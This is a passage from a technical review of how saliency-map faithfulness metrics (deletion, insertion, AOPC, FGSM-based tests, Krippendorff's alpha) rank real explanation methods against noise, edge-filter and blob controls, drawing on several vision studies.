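Noise leads Grad-CAM by only 0.008, and the spreads are many times larger than this gap. For some maps the spread is larger than the mean. A deletion score can't be negative, so a few pairs with very high scores must be pulling those averages up. Dropping one or two pairs could easily change the order, so the averages alone don't establish that noise is better than Grad-CAM.

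The rankings within each pair are safer evidence. An uninformative map should come last every time, but on deletion noise came last in only 2 of the 15 pairs. It came last in 11 pairs on insertion from a black canvas and in 12 on insertion from a blurred one. (The paper gives the full scores only as averages, so it's unclear in how many pairs noise beat Grad-CAM itself.)

Five of the six methods that scored better than noise compute a separate value for every pixel. The simplest, Gradients, uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the image, and the Integrated Gradients family adds up gradients along a path from an empty or blurred image to the real one. Neighbouring pixels in these maps often have very different values, so deletion removes scattered pixels, much as it does with noise. The other nine methods are CAMs,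 which highlight smooth regions, and eight of them scored worse than noise.

### The damage from scattered black pixels

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) found the same problem in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, using VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs. For several saliency methods, removing the most salient pixels changed the network's output about as much as removing random ones. They attributed this to replacing removed pixels with black. A black pixel in the middle of a lawn creates sharp edges that were not in the photograph, and removing pixels in random order scatters these edges across the whole image.

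The first layer of VGG-16 processes the image in overlapping windows of 3 by 3 pixels. If 18% of the pixels turn black at random, about 83% of these windows contain at least one black pixel, compared with only about 19% if the black pixels form one solid square. Random removal therefore breaks up the texture almost everywhere, and the model's confidence may collapse regardless of what the missing pixels showed.

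The four-patch example reproduces this effect if the score also falls to 0 whenever the blanked area is in more than one piece.

| Removal order | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (true order) | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.375 |
| D, B, A, C | 1.0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.35 |
| Random order, on average | 1.0, 0.75, 0.25, 0.125, 0 | 0.406 |

The order D, B, A, C starts with the least important patch and still beats the true order, because its second step splits the blanked area in two. Under this rule, 11 of the 24 possible orders beat the true one. The chance level also falls from 0.50 to 0.406, so a perfect map scores only slightly better than chance.

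In real networks, the location of the removed pixels and how scattered they are both affect the score. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, tried to separate these effects. They used pixel flipping, the removal test on which AOPC is based, with VGG-16 and ImageNet. At first, removing pixels at random lowered the class score faster than removing them in Grad-CAM's order, but this advantage faded as more of the image was removed. Among the six real methods tested, the three that pick out isolated pixels always beat the three that pick out connected regions.

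They then took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of 50,176 in the image, and removed pixels from that set in random order. This did more damage than either Grad-CAM's own order or a fully random one. Grad-CAM's map therefore seems to contain information, because scattered removal inside its region does more damage than scattered removal across the whole image. This doesn't show up in the ordinary test because Grad-CAM's order removes the region as a solid block. The advantage of scattering was largest when about half of the chosen pixels were gone, and it disappeared as the holes merged.

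The experiment lacks a control that removes random pixels from a randomly placed region of the same size, which would show how much of the effect comes from the location Grad-CAM highlights. Confining the black pixels to one region also makes them denser, and the density alone might cause some of the damage. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they couldn't change one factor while holding the others fixed.

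### When a solid blob does more damage

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report the opposite effect on brain scans. The coarse version of their method uses a single 8 by 8 grid, and the finer version adds a 30 by 30 grid. On 180 scans, the finer version had the worse deletion score, 0.510 against 0.453. They explain that a finely structured map removes scattered pixels, which degrades the image less coherently than removing one connected blob. On 180 photographs from PASCAL VOC, the two versions scored almost the same, with 0.349 for the finer one and 0.353 for the coarse one.

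Both effects are plausible, because blanking pixels removes information and also adds false edges. Scattered holes remove little information, since the pixels next to a hole usually show nearly the same thing, whereas a blob can remove a whole tumour or face. But scattered holes add many more edges. Which effect appears depends on whether the lost information or the added edges affect the network's output more.

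The size of the holes is probably one reason the studies disagree. The brain scans are 240 pixels wide, so each cell of the 30-by-30 grid covers 8 by 8 pixels. Even with the finer map, deletion therefore tends to remove small patches rather than single pixels. An 8-by-8 hole has an eighth as much edge as 64 isolated pixels, and it hides a larger connected piece of the picture.

The contrast between the fill and its surroundings should matter too. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) reports that constant and noisy fills trigger artifacts more easily than blur does, because they create sharp colour contrasts. Scattered holes should therefore do less damage with a blurred fill. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) also reports that smoother removal patterns are less likely to change a network's decision.

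The brain-scan evidence is weaker than that of Wang and Wang, who removed pixels from the same region in two different patterns. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues had no random control, and the two maps they compared differ in content as well as texture, so the finer map may simply rank the pixels of a brain scan less well.

### The same artifact in insertion

Noise came last much more often on insertion, but insertion also suffers from distribution shift. A few random pixels on a black canvas are hard to recognise, so the model's confidence stays low until much of the image has been restored. False edges improve a scattered map's deletion score but worsen its insertion score.

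This affects informative maps as well. When insertion started from a black canvas, Gradients had an average score of 0.371, the lowest of any real method and worse than the Canny edges at 0.401. On deletion, it beat both Canny and Grad-CAM. Part of that contrast probably comes from how scattered the pixels in its maps are and has little to do with whether they are the right pixels.

Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy is to remove the least salient pixels first and count a small change in the output as good. This also reverses the effect of the false edges, which now count against a random order. They say only that this partly separates the artifacts from the effect of removing important pixels. That seems right, because a smooth map creates fewer edges and could score better even if it had little to do with the model.

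Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score cancels some of the artifact. The same comparison exposed Fake-CAM's uninformative order. In the experiment by Nieradzik and colleagues, noise scored 0.302 on both tests, as a random order should when both use black. At every step of either test, the model receives a random selection of pixels on black, so the two curves mirror each other. Grad-CAM had a gap of 0.384. If the gap is computed from the averages for all 16 maps, noise ranks last with 0, Canny second to last with 0.069, and Gradients just above Canny with 0.078.

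In the four-patch example with the extra rule, the order D, B, A, C scores 0.35 on both tests, so it has no gap. The true order scores 0.625 on insertion and 0.375 on deletion, for a gap of 0.25. Comparing gaps doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because the order A, D, B, C has a slightly larger gap than the true order, at 0.275.

This difference is called symmetric relevance gain, and its inventors hoped it would make rankings depend less on the fill value. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested it with ten fills and 12 saliency methods and found that the ranking still changed with the fill.

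### How the fill value changes the ranking

Picard and colleagues show that the problem arises even in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

If black has the value 0, blacking out pixel i lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ. The best deletion order therefore ranks pixels by the product of weight and value. In this model, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the random-mask method of Petsiuk and colleagues all give that order.

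A fill that adds noise to the pixel instead of replacing it leads to a different order. The average change in the score is now proportional to wᵢ alone, and the pixel's original value drops out. Picard and colleagues conclude that Gradients and SmoothGrad are the optimal methods in this case. (Their noise lies between 0 and 1 and raises a pixel's value on average, so the lowest deletion score should come from starting with the smallest weight, not the largest as the paper states. Either way, the order depends only on the weights.)

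Suppose a bright pixel has value 0.9 and weight 1, and a darker one has value 0.3 and weight 2. Blacking them out lowers the score by 0.9 and 0.6, so the bright pixel should be deleted first. But adding the same small amount to each changes the score twice as much for the darker pixel, which ranks first by this measure. Both rankings are valid because the first measures how much a pixel contributes compared with black, and the second measures how sensitive the score is to it. With a black fill, deleting a pixel that is already black doesn't change the score, however large its weight, so a map can't get credit on the deletion test for finding it.

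Real networks show the same dependence. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. Their fills included black, the dataset's mean colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. They found that the deletion ranking changed considerably with the fill, and they warn that someone could choose a fill to favour a particular method. Insertion gave a steadier ranking on ResNet-50 but a less steady one on a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and processes them as a sequence.

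They judged each fill on whether it removed the information in the pixels and kept the image close to the training data. They measured the first by how far the network's class scores fell, and the second by the distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and that of the nearest training image. Existing fills could not do both, because the more information a fill removed, the further it pushed the images from the training data.

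*Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same trade-off for blur, where a larger radius removes more information but is more likely to create artifacts. It uses a radius of 14 so that accuracy on fully blurred images drops to zero.

On average, about 80% of the insertion score in Picard and colleagues' experiment came from images far from the training data. The steadier ranking may therefore reflect how quickly each method's insertion order makes the image look normal again. Most of the deletion score came from early steps, when the image was still fairly close to the training data. But Wang and Wang found that random removal did better than Grad-CAM in the early steps, so deletion is still vulnerable to noise.

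*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* shows the shift visually by plotting a ResNet-50's internal representations of 100 bird photographs during deletion and insertion, along with those of 500 unaltered photographs. When 40% of a photograph is blacked out, its representation is already far from those of the unaltered photographs. Blurred images stay somewhat closer, probably because blur keeps the coarse structure of the picture.

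The test could instead fill the deleted region with realistic content from a generative model. Picard and colleagues object to this, giving the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, so the test removes it, but the generative model generates more snow in its place. The evidence remains, so the faithful map gets a poor score.

Their own fill is an image optimised so that the input to the network's last layer is as close to zero as possible. It differs from network to network, and it gave a better balance between removing information and staying close to the training data. They evaluated it on those two properties, which doesn't tell us whether a noise map would come last with it. ROAD's noisy blend is simpler, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), which introduced it, reports that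 original and filled pixels are much harder to tell apart with it than with a fixed value. (Retraining the network on altered images is another way to deal with the shift, but it has problems of its own.)

### From a tie to last place in breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how much an uninformative map's score can depend on how patches are removed. The study used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Poolpol and colleagues scored six class-specific saliency methods and a random ranking of patches on 116 test scans, using four ways of removing a patch.

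| How a patch was removed | Deletion, random ranking | Deletion, real methods |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 to 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 to 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 to 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 to 0.417 |

With black patches, the random ranking is level with the real methods and beats one of them, HiResCAM. With attention masking it is clearly the worst. (Elsewhere the paper gives scores of about 0.45 for two of the real methods under attention masking, but the random ranking is still last.)

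Poolpol and colleagues set the "black" fill to ten standard deviations below the mean, which is outside the range of intensities in any test scan. The lowest intensity in the scan also looks dark, but it occurs in the model's training data. With that fill, the random ranking scores well below Grad-CAM.

The black scores may be so similar because they are near a floor. Since the three class probabilities add up to 1, a model that gave the same output for every altered scan would have an average confidence of one third across the three classes. Scores of about 0.35 for every map would fit a model that stops responding to the scan almost as soon as the first black patches appear, which would leave little room for a good map to beat a random one.

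Attention masking needs no fill value. A transformer processes each patch using information from the others, and masking excludes the removed patches from this step. Poolpol and colleagues prefer this approach because the model then works with fewer patches, none of which has an unnatural intensity. An ordinary convolutional network still needs a fill value.

Besides the fill, the type of network may matter. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing removal tests clearly separated random pixel selection from real methods on only one of its classifiers, a vision transformer. The breast scans show that the tests can still fail on a transformer if the fill is extreme. That transformer classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the exact scores may not carry over to stronger models.

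Researchers who can't avoid a fill can at least use more than one. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) reports deletion scores with both a black and a blurred fill, on the grounds that agreement between them is more informative than either score alone. But agreement is only reassuring if the two fills fail in different ways, and including a random saliency map in the results for each fill would help check this.

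### Using the map's values as well as its order

Even with a better fill, the deletion test would still ignore the map's values, so *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* proposes three additional metrics. One of them, sparsity, is the map's maximum divided by its mean after the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It measures how concentrated the map is without using the model, so an uninformative map can be designed to have any sparsity. Uniform noise would score about 2, and a map with a single bright pixel would score very high.

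The other two metrics, deletion correlation and insertion correlation, involve the model. At each step of a deletion test, the researcher records the map's value for the removed area and the resulting fall in the class score. Deletion correlation is the correlation between the map values and the falls in score, and insertion correlation is the equivalent for restoring pixels. A map whose values are proportional to each area's effect would score 1.

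A random map can score above zero on deletion correlation. The test blacks out the areas with the highest values first, so if the first few patches destroy the model's confidence, the largest falls in the score coincide with the highest values even when the map is noise. Suppose a noise map ranks four areas in the order D, B, A, C, with values 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Under the extra rule, the score falls by 0.1, 0.9, 0 and 0, and the correlation is 0.36. The paper reports 0.35 for Grad-CAM on bird photographs. The two settings aren't comparable, but without a row for noise in its results, it's hard to say how much of that 0.35 reflects a well-calibrated map.

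### Undoing an adversarial perturbation

Nieradzik and colleagues wanted to avoid removing pixels at all. Their substitute relies on an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image that is designed to make a network misclassify it. They use the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which needs only one step:

X* = X + ε · sign(∂L/∂X)

Here X is the image, L is the network's loss (high when its confidence in the correct class is low) and ε is 1/255. Every colour value goes up or down by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, in whichever direction increases the loss. People can't see the difference, but the network's confidence usually falls sharply.

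The metric is in effect an insertion test. It starts from the perturbed image, which looks just like the photograph, and restores the original pixels. Nieradzik and colleagues skip images on which the attack fails. On the chest X-rays, the attack succeeded 95.8% of the time, and a stronger attack that always succeeded gave the same ranking of methods.

On this metric, noise came last and the Canny edges second to last in all 15 pairs. Noise averaged 0.281, Canny 0.315, and every real method at least 0.430. The curves were also steadier, with confidence rising or staying level in 97% of the steps, whereas on deletion it moved in the expected direction in only 65%.

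The 15 rankings also agreed more with each other, though still only modestly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.466, compared with 0.236 for deletion and 0.432 for insertion from a blurred canvas.

There is a good mathematical reason to expect a metric built from gradients to give higher scores to maps built from gradients. For a small perturbation, undoing the change to pixel i lowers the loss by roughly ε · |∂L/∂xᵢ|. To a first approximation, undoing the changes in order of gradient size, largest first, therefore restores confidence fastest, and the Gradients method computes essentially this order.

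| Map | Insertion from blur | FGSM score |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.707 | 0.562 |
| Gradients | 0.638 | 0.544 |
| ReciproCAM | 0.794 | 0.495 |
| Score-CAM | 0.764 | 0.492 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.712 | 0.488 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.786 | 0.477 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.758 | 0.454 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.697 | 0.452 |
| Canny edges | 0.564 | 0.315 |
| Uniform noise | 0.528 | 0.281 |

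The results partly support the objection. Gradients was the worst real method on both insertion tests, but here it ranks second only to SmoothGrad, which averages the same gradients. However, two other gradient-based methods, Blur Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients, rank below Grad-CAM, while ReciproCAM and Score-CAM, which use no gradients, rank above it.

The bias therefore seems to favour maps of local sensitivity rather than gradient-based maps in general. In the linear example, FGSM would rank the darker pixel with weight 2 above the bright one, while deletion with a black fill would rank them the other way round. Sensitivity is reasonable to measure, but it is only one meaning of importance, and Nieradzik and colleagues go too far when they conclude that SmoothGrad is clearly the best map.

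They also report that the best-looking of four SmoothGrad settings scores best on their metric, while one with visible grid artifacts scores best on deletion. Looking better is evidence that a map is plausible, more than that it is faithful to the model.

It's also doubtful that the perturbed images are free of distribution shift. Their colours are almost unchanged, but the perturbation is designed to make the network fail on a picture that any person would recognise, and ordinary photographs rarely cause such failures. A better test than comparing colours would be to measure the distance between the network's internal representations of the perturbed images and those of the training images, as Picard and colleagues did for fills.

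The bias towards sensitivity doesn't explain why noise comes last, because the CAMs also beat noise by a wide margin. The FGSM metric is clearly better than deletion on this check. But a metric that only measured how closely a map resembled the gradient would probably also rank noise last, so passing the check doesn't settle whether the metric ranks the real methods correctly.

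## Edge filters and centred blobs ranked among real methods

An edge filter is a harder control than noise because its output can look much like a real saliency map. Tomsett and colleagues scored an edge filter alongside four real methods. It ranked low when they removed the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) and highest when they removed the least relevant pixels first (LeRF).

### An edge filter on 10,000 small photographs

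They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, each only 32 by 32 pixels. The network classified 86% of the test images correctly. They then computed five maps for each of the 10,000 test images:

- sensitivity, the size of the gradient at each pixel
- gradient × input, the gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value
- deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels
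- SHAP, which approximates a rule from game theory for sharing credit among players
- the Sobel edge filter

They set the chance level by averaging the scores of 100 random pixel orders. The main metric was AOPC. They removed one pixel at a time, up to 100 of the 1,024, and replaced each with either the dataset's mean colour or a random colour.

Under MoRF, gradient × input scored best with the mean colour and SHAP scored best with random colours, while the edge filter ranked low. Under LeRF, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, SHAP came third and gradient × input came last.

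They say the edge filter did well on LeRF because it gives values near zero to flat areas such as sky, so LeRF removes those first. Painting part of a sky in the mean colour removes little that would help a classifier, so the model's confidence hardly falls. Deep Taylor decomposition also gives low values to large, flat areas, which would explain why it did well too.

MoRF replaces the pixels along the edges, but filling them with the mean colour doesn't erase the outline. If a ship's hull with a brightness of 0.2 meets a sky of 0.8, and the pixels along the boundary change to 0.5, the single step of 0.6 becomes two steps of 0.3. The outline is fainter but still visible. Random colours break it up more thoroughly, and the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition both had better MoRF scores with random colours than with the mean colour.

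The mean colour can't fully explain the LeRF result, because the ranking stayed the same with random colours, which turn a smooth sky into speckle. The flat areas in these photographs are probably mostly background that the network hardly uses. If so, the edge filter's ranking of them as least relevant is partly correct.

Gradient × input and SHAP did worse than random under LeRF, partly because of how the test ordered negative values. Both methods give negative values to pixels that count against the class, and LeRF removed the most negative pixels first, even though the maps had marked them as strong evidence. Removing evidence against a class should raise the model's confidence, but the confidence was already above 0.99 on 59% of the images and had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than random. Ordering the pixels by absolute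 value might have given a different ranking.

### Why MoRF and LeRF disagree

In the four-patch example, the two removal orders can't give conflicting results if the test continues until every patch is removed, because the areas under their curves sum to the full score. The results can conflict if the test stops early or if the network's response to one patch depends on the others.

The CIFAR-10 test ended after about a tenth of the pixels, so MoRF tested only the top tenth of each map and LeRF only the bottom tenth. Suppose the true order of four patches is A, B, C, D, but a map ranks them C, B, A, D, and each test removes a single patch. LeRF removes D and the score falls by 0.1, which is the best possible result. MoRF removes C and the score falls by 0.2, which is less than the 0.25 expected from a random order. The two tests correctly give different results, because the map identifies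 the least important patch but not the most important one. The same may well be true of an edge filter.

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) illustrates the second cause with a photograph of a ship. If a map's most relevant pixels form a solid block, the map scores well under MoRF, which can remove the ship's whole outline, but poorly under LeRF, which removes the whole sky. If the relevant pixels are scattered, neither order completely removes any part of the picture, so the map scores poorly under MoRF and well under LeRF. This argument accounts only for lost information. When removed pixels are replaced with black, the false edges around scattered holes can reverse the MoRF result, as they probably did in Wang and Wang's experiments.

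The fill seems to account for much of the disagreement between MoRF and LeRF. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* reports the rank correlation between the two for eight methods on CIFAR-10. It was 0.01 when removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour, and 0.58 when they were replaced with the noisy blend of neighbouring pixels that ROAD uses. The remaining disagreement need not be an error, because some methods may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

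Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, show that the fill can determine whether a method ranks better under MoRF or LeRF. Integrated Gradients ranks first of three methods under MoRF and last under LeRF when the fill comes from a random training photograph, and its two ranks swap when the fill comes from a generative model.

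They invented symmetric relevance gain and report that it gives consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing parts of an image. Picard and colleagues got less favourable results when they tested the same measure. Unlike a random order, an edge filter can have a positive gain on average, for example if it correctly identifies the irrelevant pixels and does no worse than chance on the relevant ones.

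Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. They tested 14 methods on 256 images from each of eight datasets and found strong negative correlations between MoRF and LeRF scores. They concluded that the two are largely redundant, so researchers could save time by running only one.

But these correlations compare a given method's scores across images, whereas the reversal on CIFAR-10 concerns the average ranking of the methods. On some images, the model loses confidence quickly whatever order the pixels are removed in, so every map gets a good MoRF score and a poor LeRF score. Tomsett and colleagues saw this pattern in photographs of frogs. If Gevaert and colleagues first adjusted all their scores so that higher is better, images of this kind alone could have produced the negative correlations.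 If they used the raw scores, a negative correlation would mean that maps that score well on MoRF also tend to score well on LeRF.

Either way, running only one order is risky. Someone who used only LeRF on CIFAR-10 would have seen the edge filter ranked first, with no second result to contradict it.

### Krippendorff's alpha

These rankings are averages over thousands of images, but someone looking at a saliency map usually cares about one image. Tomsett and colleagues therefore also computed Krippendorff's alpha, their measure of agreement between images:

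α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the disagreement between the rankings from different images, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. With many images and no ties, alpha is in effect the rank correlation between the rankings from two images, averaged over all pairs of images.

When only two methods are compared and one wins on a share p of a large number of images, alpha is (2p − 1)². It is 0 when each method wins half the time and 0.25 when one wins on 75% of the images. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and alpha reaches 0.65 only when the same method wins on about 90% of the images.

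The table shows alpha for the CIFAR-10 experiment. The two AOPC versions remove 100 pixels. The third metric, called faithfulness, removes one pixel at a time and correlates the map's values with the changes in confidence.

| Metric | Mean colour, with edge filter | Mean colour, real methods only | Random colours, with edge filter | Random colours, real methods only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF AOPC | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
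| LeRF AOPC | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha is 0.48, well below 0.65. Part of that value comes from the edge filter, which ranked low on most images under MoRF and so made the rankings look more consistent. Among the four real methods alone, which are the ones a user would choose between, alpha was at most 0.37.

With the mean colour and the edge filter included, MoRF's alpha rose from 0.29 after 20 removals to 0.48 after 100, when the test ended. A longer test might raise it somewhat further.

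The average ranking can be right even when alpha is low. With 10,000 images, the averages were very precise, but they are a poor guide to which method will have the best map for the next image. The metric may not be at fault either, since one method may really be better on frogs and another on ships. Tomsett and colleagues caution that they studied a single network and that their results may not apply elsewhere. Gevaert and colleagues later found mostly low alpha values on their eight datasets too, and insertion was among the least consistent metrics.

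Across images, faithfulness scores also correlated weakly with MoRF AOPC scores, at 0.00 to 0.34 depending on the saliency method. Two versions of MoRF AOPC with different fills correlated better with each other, at 0.57 to 0.77. Faithfulness ranked the edge filter last with both fills, but its average was close to zero for every method, so it barely separated the real maps from the control.

Changing how the model is trained can raise alpha. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, added masked images to the training data to make the network more familiar with the altered images used in fidelity tests, and used a training loss that discourages overconfidence. In tests of 12 saliency methods, these changes raised alpha by an average of about 0.07 across eight metrics and five datasets.

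The effect varied a good deal. On photographs of cars, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for the reverse of average drop, a metric that hides the areas the map highlights. Alpha for average drop fell from 0.61 to 0.50.

The alpha of 0.61 for the ordinary network is higher than any value in the CIFAR-10 table, yet it is for a metric that gives Fake-CAM a nearly perfect score. Fake-CAM would come first on almost every image, so adding it to the comparison would probably raise alpha further. A metric can therefore look reliable because the same errors recur so regularly. Gevaert and colleagues advise researchers to run a small pilot study and choose metrics with a high alpha and low correlations with each other, but that procedure would not exclude a metric with a consistent flaw.

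Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found even higher alpha values with a different kind of test. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from the target class and two from other classes. One of their metrics, precision, is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the two target photographs, so chance level is 0.5. On a ResNet-50, precision had an alpha of 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

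They point out that a map with a single relevant pixel could get a perfect score while giving the user almost no information. The pixel would have to lie on one of the target photographs, so a randomly chosen pixel would succeed only half the time. A method that always placed it correctly would reflect something about the model or the class, but its map would not show which parts of the photograph mattered.

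### Noise, edges and a blob on 14 metrics

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) used a wider set of controls, scoring nine real methods and three dummy maps on 14 metrics. The dummies were uniform noise, a Sobel filter and a Gaussian blob, highest in the centre of the image and fading smoothly outwards. They ran a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 on 2,000 random ImageNet photographs, and another ResNet-50 on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images.

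Six of the metrics measured faithfulness, and black was the default fill. Stassin and colleagues expected all six to rank the dummies low, because none of the dummies is designed to find the pixels that matter to the model. No metric ranked all three low on every combination of network and dataset.

Noise ranked well on pixel flipping and selectivity with the ResNet-50s. Pixel flipping is essentially the deletion test, so noise's high rank there fits its earlier results. Selectivity is a version that removes whole patches, 14 by 14 pixels on ImageNet, so isolated black pixels can't explain why noise ranked well on it. Noise would still scatter the black patches across the picture, though.

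Selectivity was also the faithfulness metric least affected by the fill. Kendall's tau was above 0.85 between every pair of its rankings with black, white and two kinds of random fill. Here too, a metric gave consistent results but was still vulnerable to noise.

On the monotonicity metric, the blob ranked best on one dataset and worst on another. This metric adds parts of the image from least to most important and records how often the model's confidence rises. Like average increase, it ignores the size of each change. With the blob, the image fills in from the border towards the centre, so the result may depend on how much of the subject lies near the border, which probably differs between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs.

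On VGG-16, the average ranks of all the maps were very close together, so a dummy's position means little. The evidence from the ResNet-50s is stronger, but Stassin and colleagues report average ranks without a margin of error, so it's hard to tell how far noise was from the real methods ranked just above and below it.

They also found that gradient-based methods, whose maps pick out scattered pixels, usually beat smoother maps on faithfulness metrics. They recommend using some of these metrics only to compare similar kinds of map, such as CAMs with other CAMs. By the same reasoning, noise is a fair control for gradient maps because both have fine, irregular texture, while a blob is a better control for the smooth maps of a CAM method.

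The other eight metrics measure a map's stability, its conciseness, and its response to changes in the model or the class, rather than its fidelity. The dummies scored about as expected on most of them.

| Property | Noise | Edge filter | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability when the image changes slightly (maximum and average sensitivity) | Poor | Poor | Best |
| Response to a randomised model or another class | Mostly good | Poor | Poor |
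| Conciseness | No clear expectation | No clear expectation | Poor |

The centred blob never changes, so it is perfectly stable but can't reflect a change of model. Noise does well on the randomisation metrics only because each draw differs from the last.

A third stability metric, the local Lipschitz estimate, ranked the edge filter among the best methods. This high rank may be correct. A Sobel filter only takes differences between nearby pixels, so a small change in the image can cause only a proportionally small change in its output, while the gradients of a deep network can change much more abruptly. Stassin and colleagues consider the rank a flaw because they expected small changes in the image to produce new edges, but that expectation is doubtful. If the high rank is correct, the filter's poor ranks on the other two stability metrics are surprising.

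### What edge filters and blobs get right

An edge filter, like a centred blob, can deserve a good faithfulness score, because its map often overlaps with the pixels that a classifier uses. Convolutional networks usually learn to detect edges in their first layers, and outlines help to identify objects.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that an ImageNet image may contain only a single object that is aligned and centred. This gives a centred blob an advantage that noise doesn't have, so a high rank for noise is clearer evidence against a metric.

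The four-patch example shows how large the blob's advantage can be. Suppose the subject occupies the two middle patches, B and C. Suppose also that a blob peaking slightly left of centre ranks the patches B, C, A, D, and that two networks classify the same photograph, one using the subject and the other using the background.

| Network | Contributions of A, B, C and D | Deletion score of the blob | Best possible score |
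|---|---|---|---|
| Uses mainly the subject | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Uses mainly the background | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.575 | 0.375 |

The chance level is 0.50 for both networks. The blob happens to be the correct ranking for the first network, so its perfect score there is justified, but it scores worse than chance for the second. A faithful method would score 0.375 for both, because its map would change with the network.

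Photographs usually have their subject near the centre, so if most classifiers rely mainly on the subject, a centred blob should beat noise on average, even on a perfect metric. Stassin and colleagues therefore ask too much when they expect a reliable metric to rank all three dummies at the bottom. The real methods should still beat the blob if they add information beyond what the usual layout of a photograph suggests.

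The same applies to the edge filter's LeRF score on CIFAR-10. The filter may have correctly identified pixels that the network didn't use, even though it takes no information from the network. Its low rank under MoRF suggests that it was much worse at identifying the pixels the network did use.

Which control is harder to beat also depends on the metric, as Nieradzik and colleagues' scores for noise and Canny edges showed, so a method that beats one control may not beat the other. Gevaert and colleagues use noise as their standard control and suggest an edge filter as an alternative, but including both would be safer.

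A mosaic like those of Fresz and colleagues would remove most of these advantages. A blob in the middle of the mosaic covers the four photographs equally, so half of it falls on the target class and its precision is 0.5, the chance level. An edge filter gives the same map whichever class is the target, and any method that does this also averages 0.5 if each class in the mosaic takes a turn as the target.

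This works only if the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class. Fresz and colleagues also made mosaics from two similar breeds of mountain dog, where a network might reasonably find evidence for one breed in a picture of the other. Precision was much lower on these than on the cats and sports cars, but a low score there doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong.

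## Random deletion and randomly placed heatmaps in applied studies

Several 2026 papers on applied classifiers scored a random control alongside their heatmaps. The control is usually a random order of removal. On images of polyps and diseased leaves, random removal lowered the model's output more than any of the class activation maps (CAMs) did.

### Polyps and leaves

Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026), in *endoExplain*, trained a convolutional network to recognise polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel, in colonoscopy images. They kept 1,000 polyp images out of the training data and computed five kinds of CAM for each. In a single-step deletion test, they replaced the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest with the mean ImageNet colour and measured how far the logit fell (the class score before the network converts it to a probability). As a control, they replaced a random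 20% of the image, with 20 draws per image.

| Pixels replaced | Fall in logit, 172 high-score images | Fall in logit, all 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 1.906 | 0.562 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.687 | −0.192 |
| HiResCAM | 1.657 | 0.321 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.798 | −0.359 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.672 | −0.370 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.518 | −0.600 |

A larger fall is better, and a negative number means that the logit rose. The high-score images are those the network scored at 0.90 or above. On these, random removal's lead over Eigen-CAM and HiResCAM is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Across all 1,000 images, the interval for random removal (0.474 to 0.656) lies above the one for HiResCAM (0.243 to 0.399).

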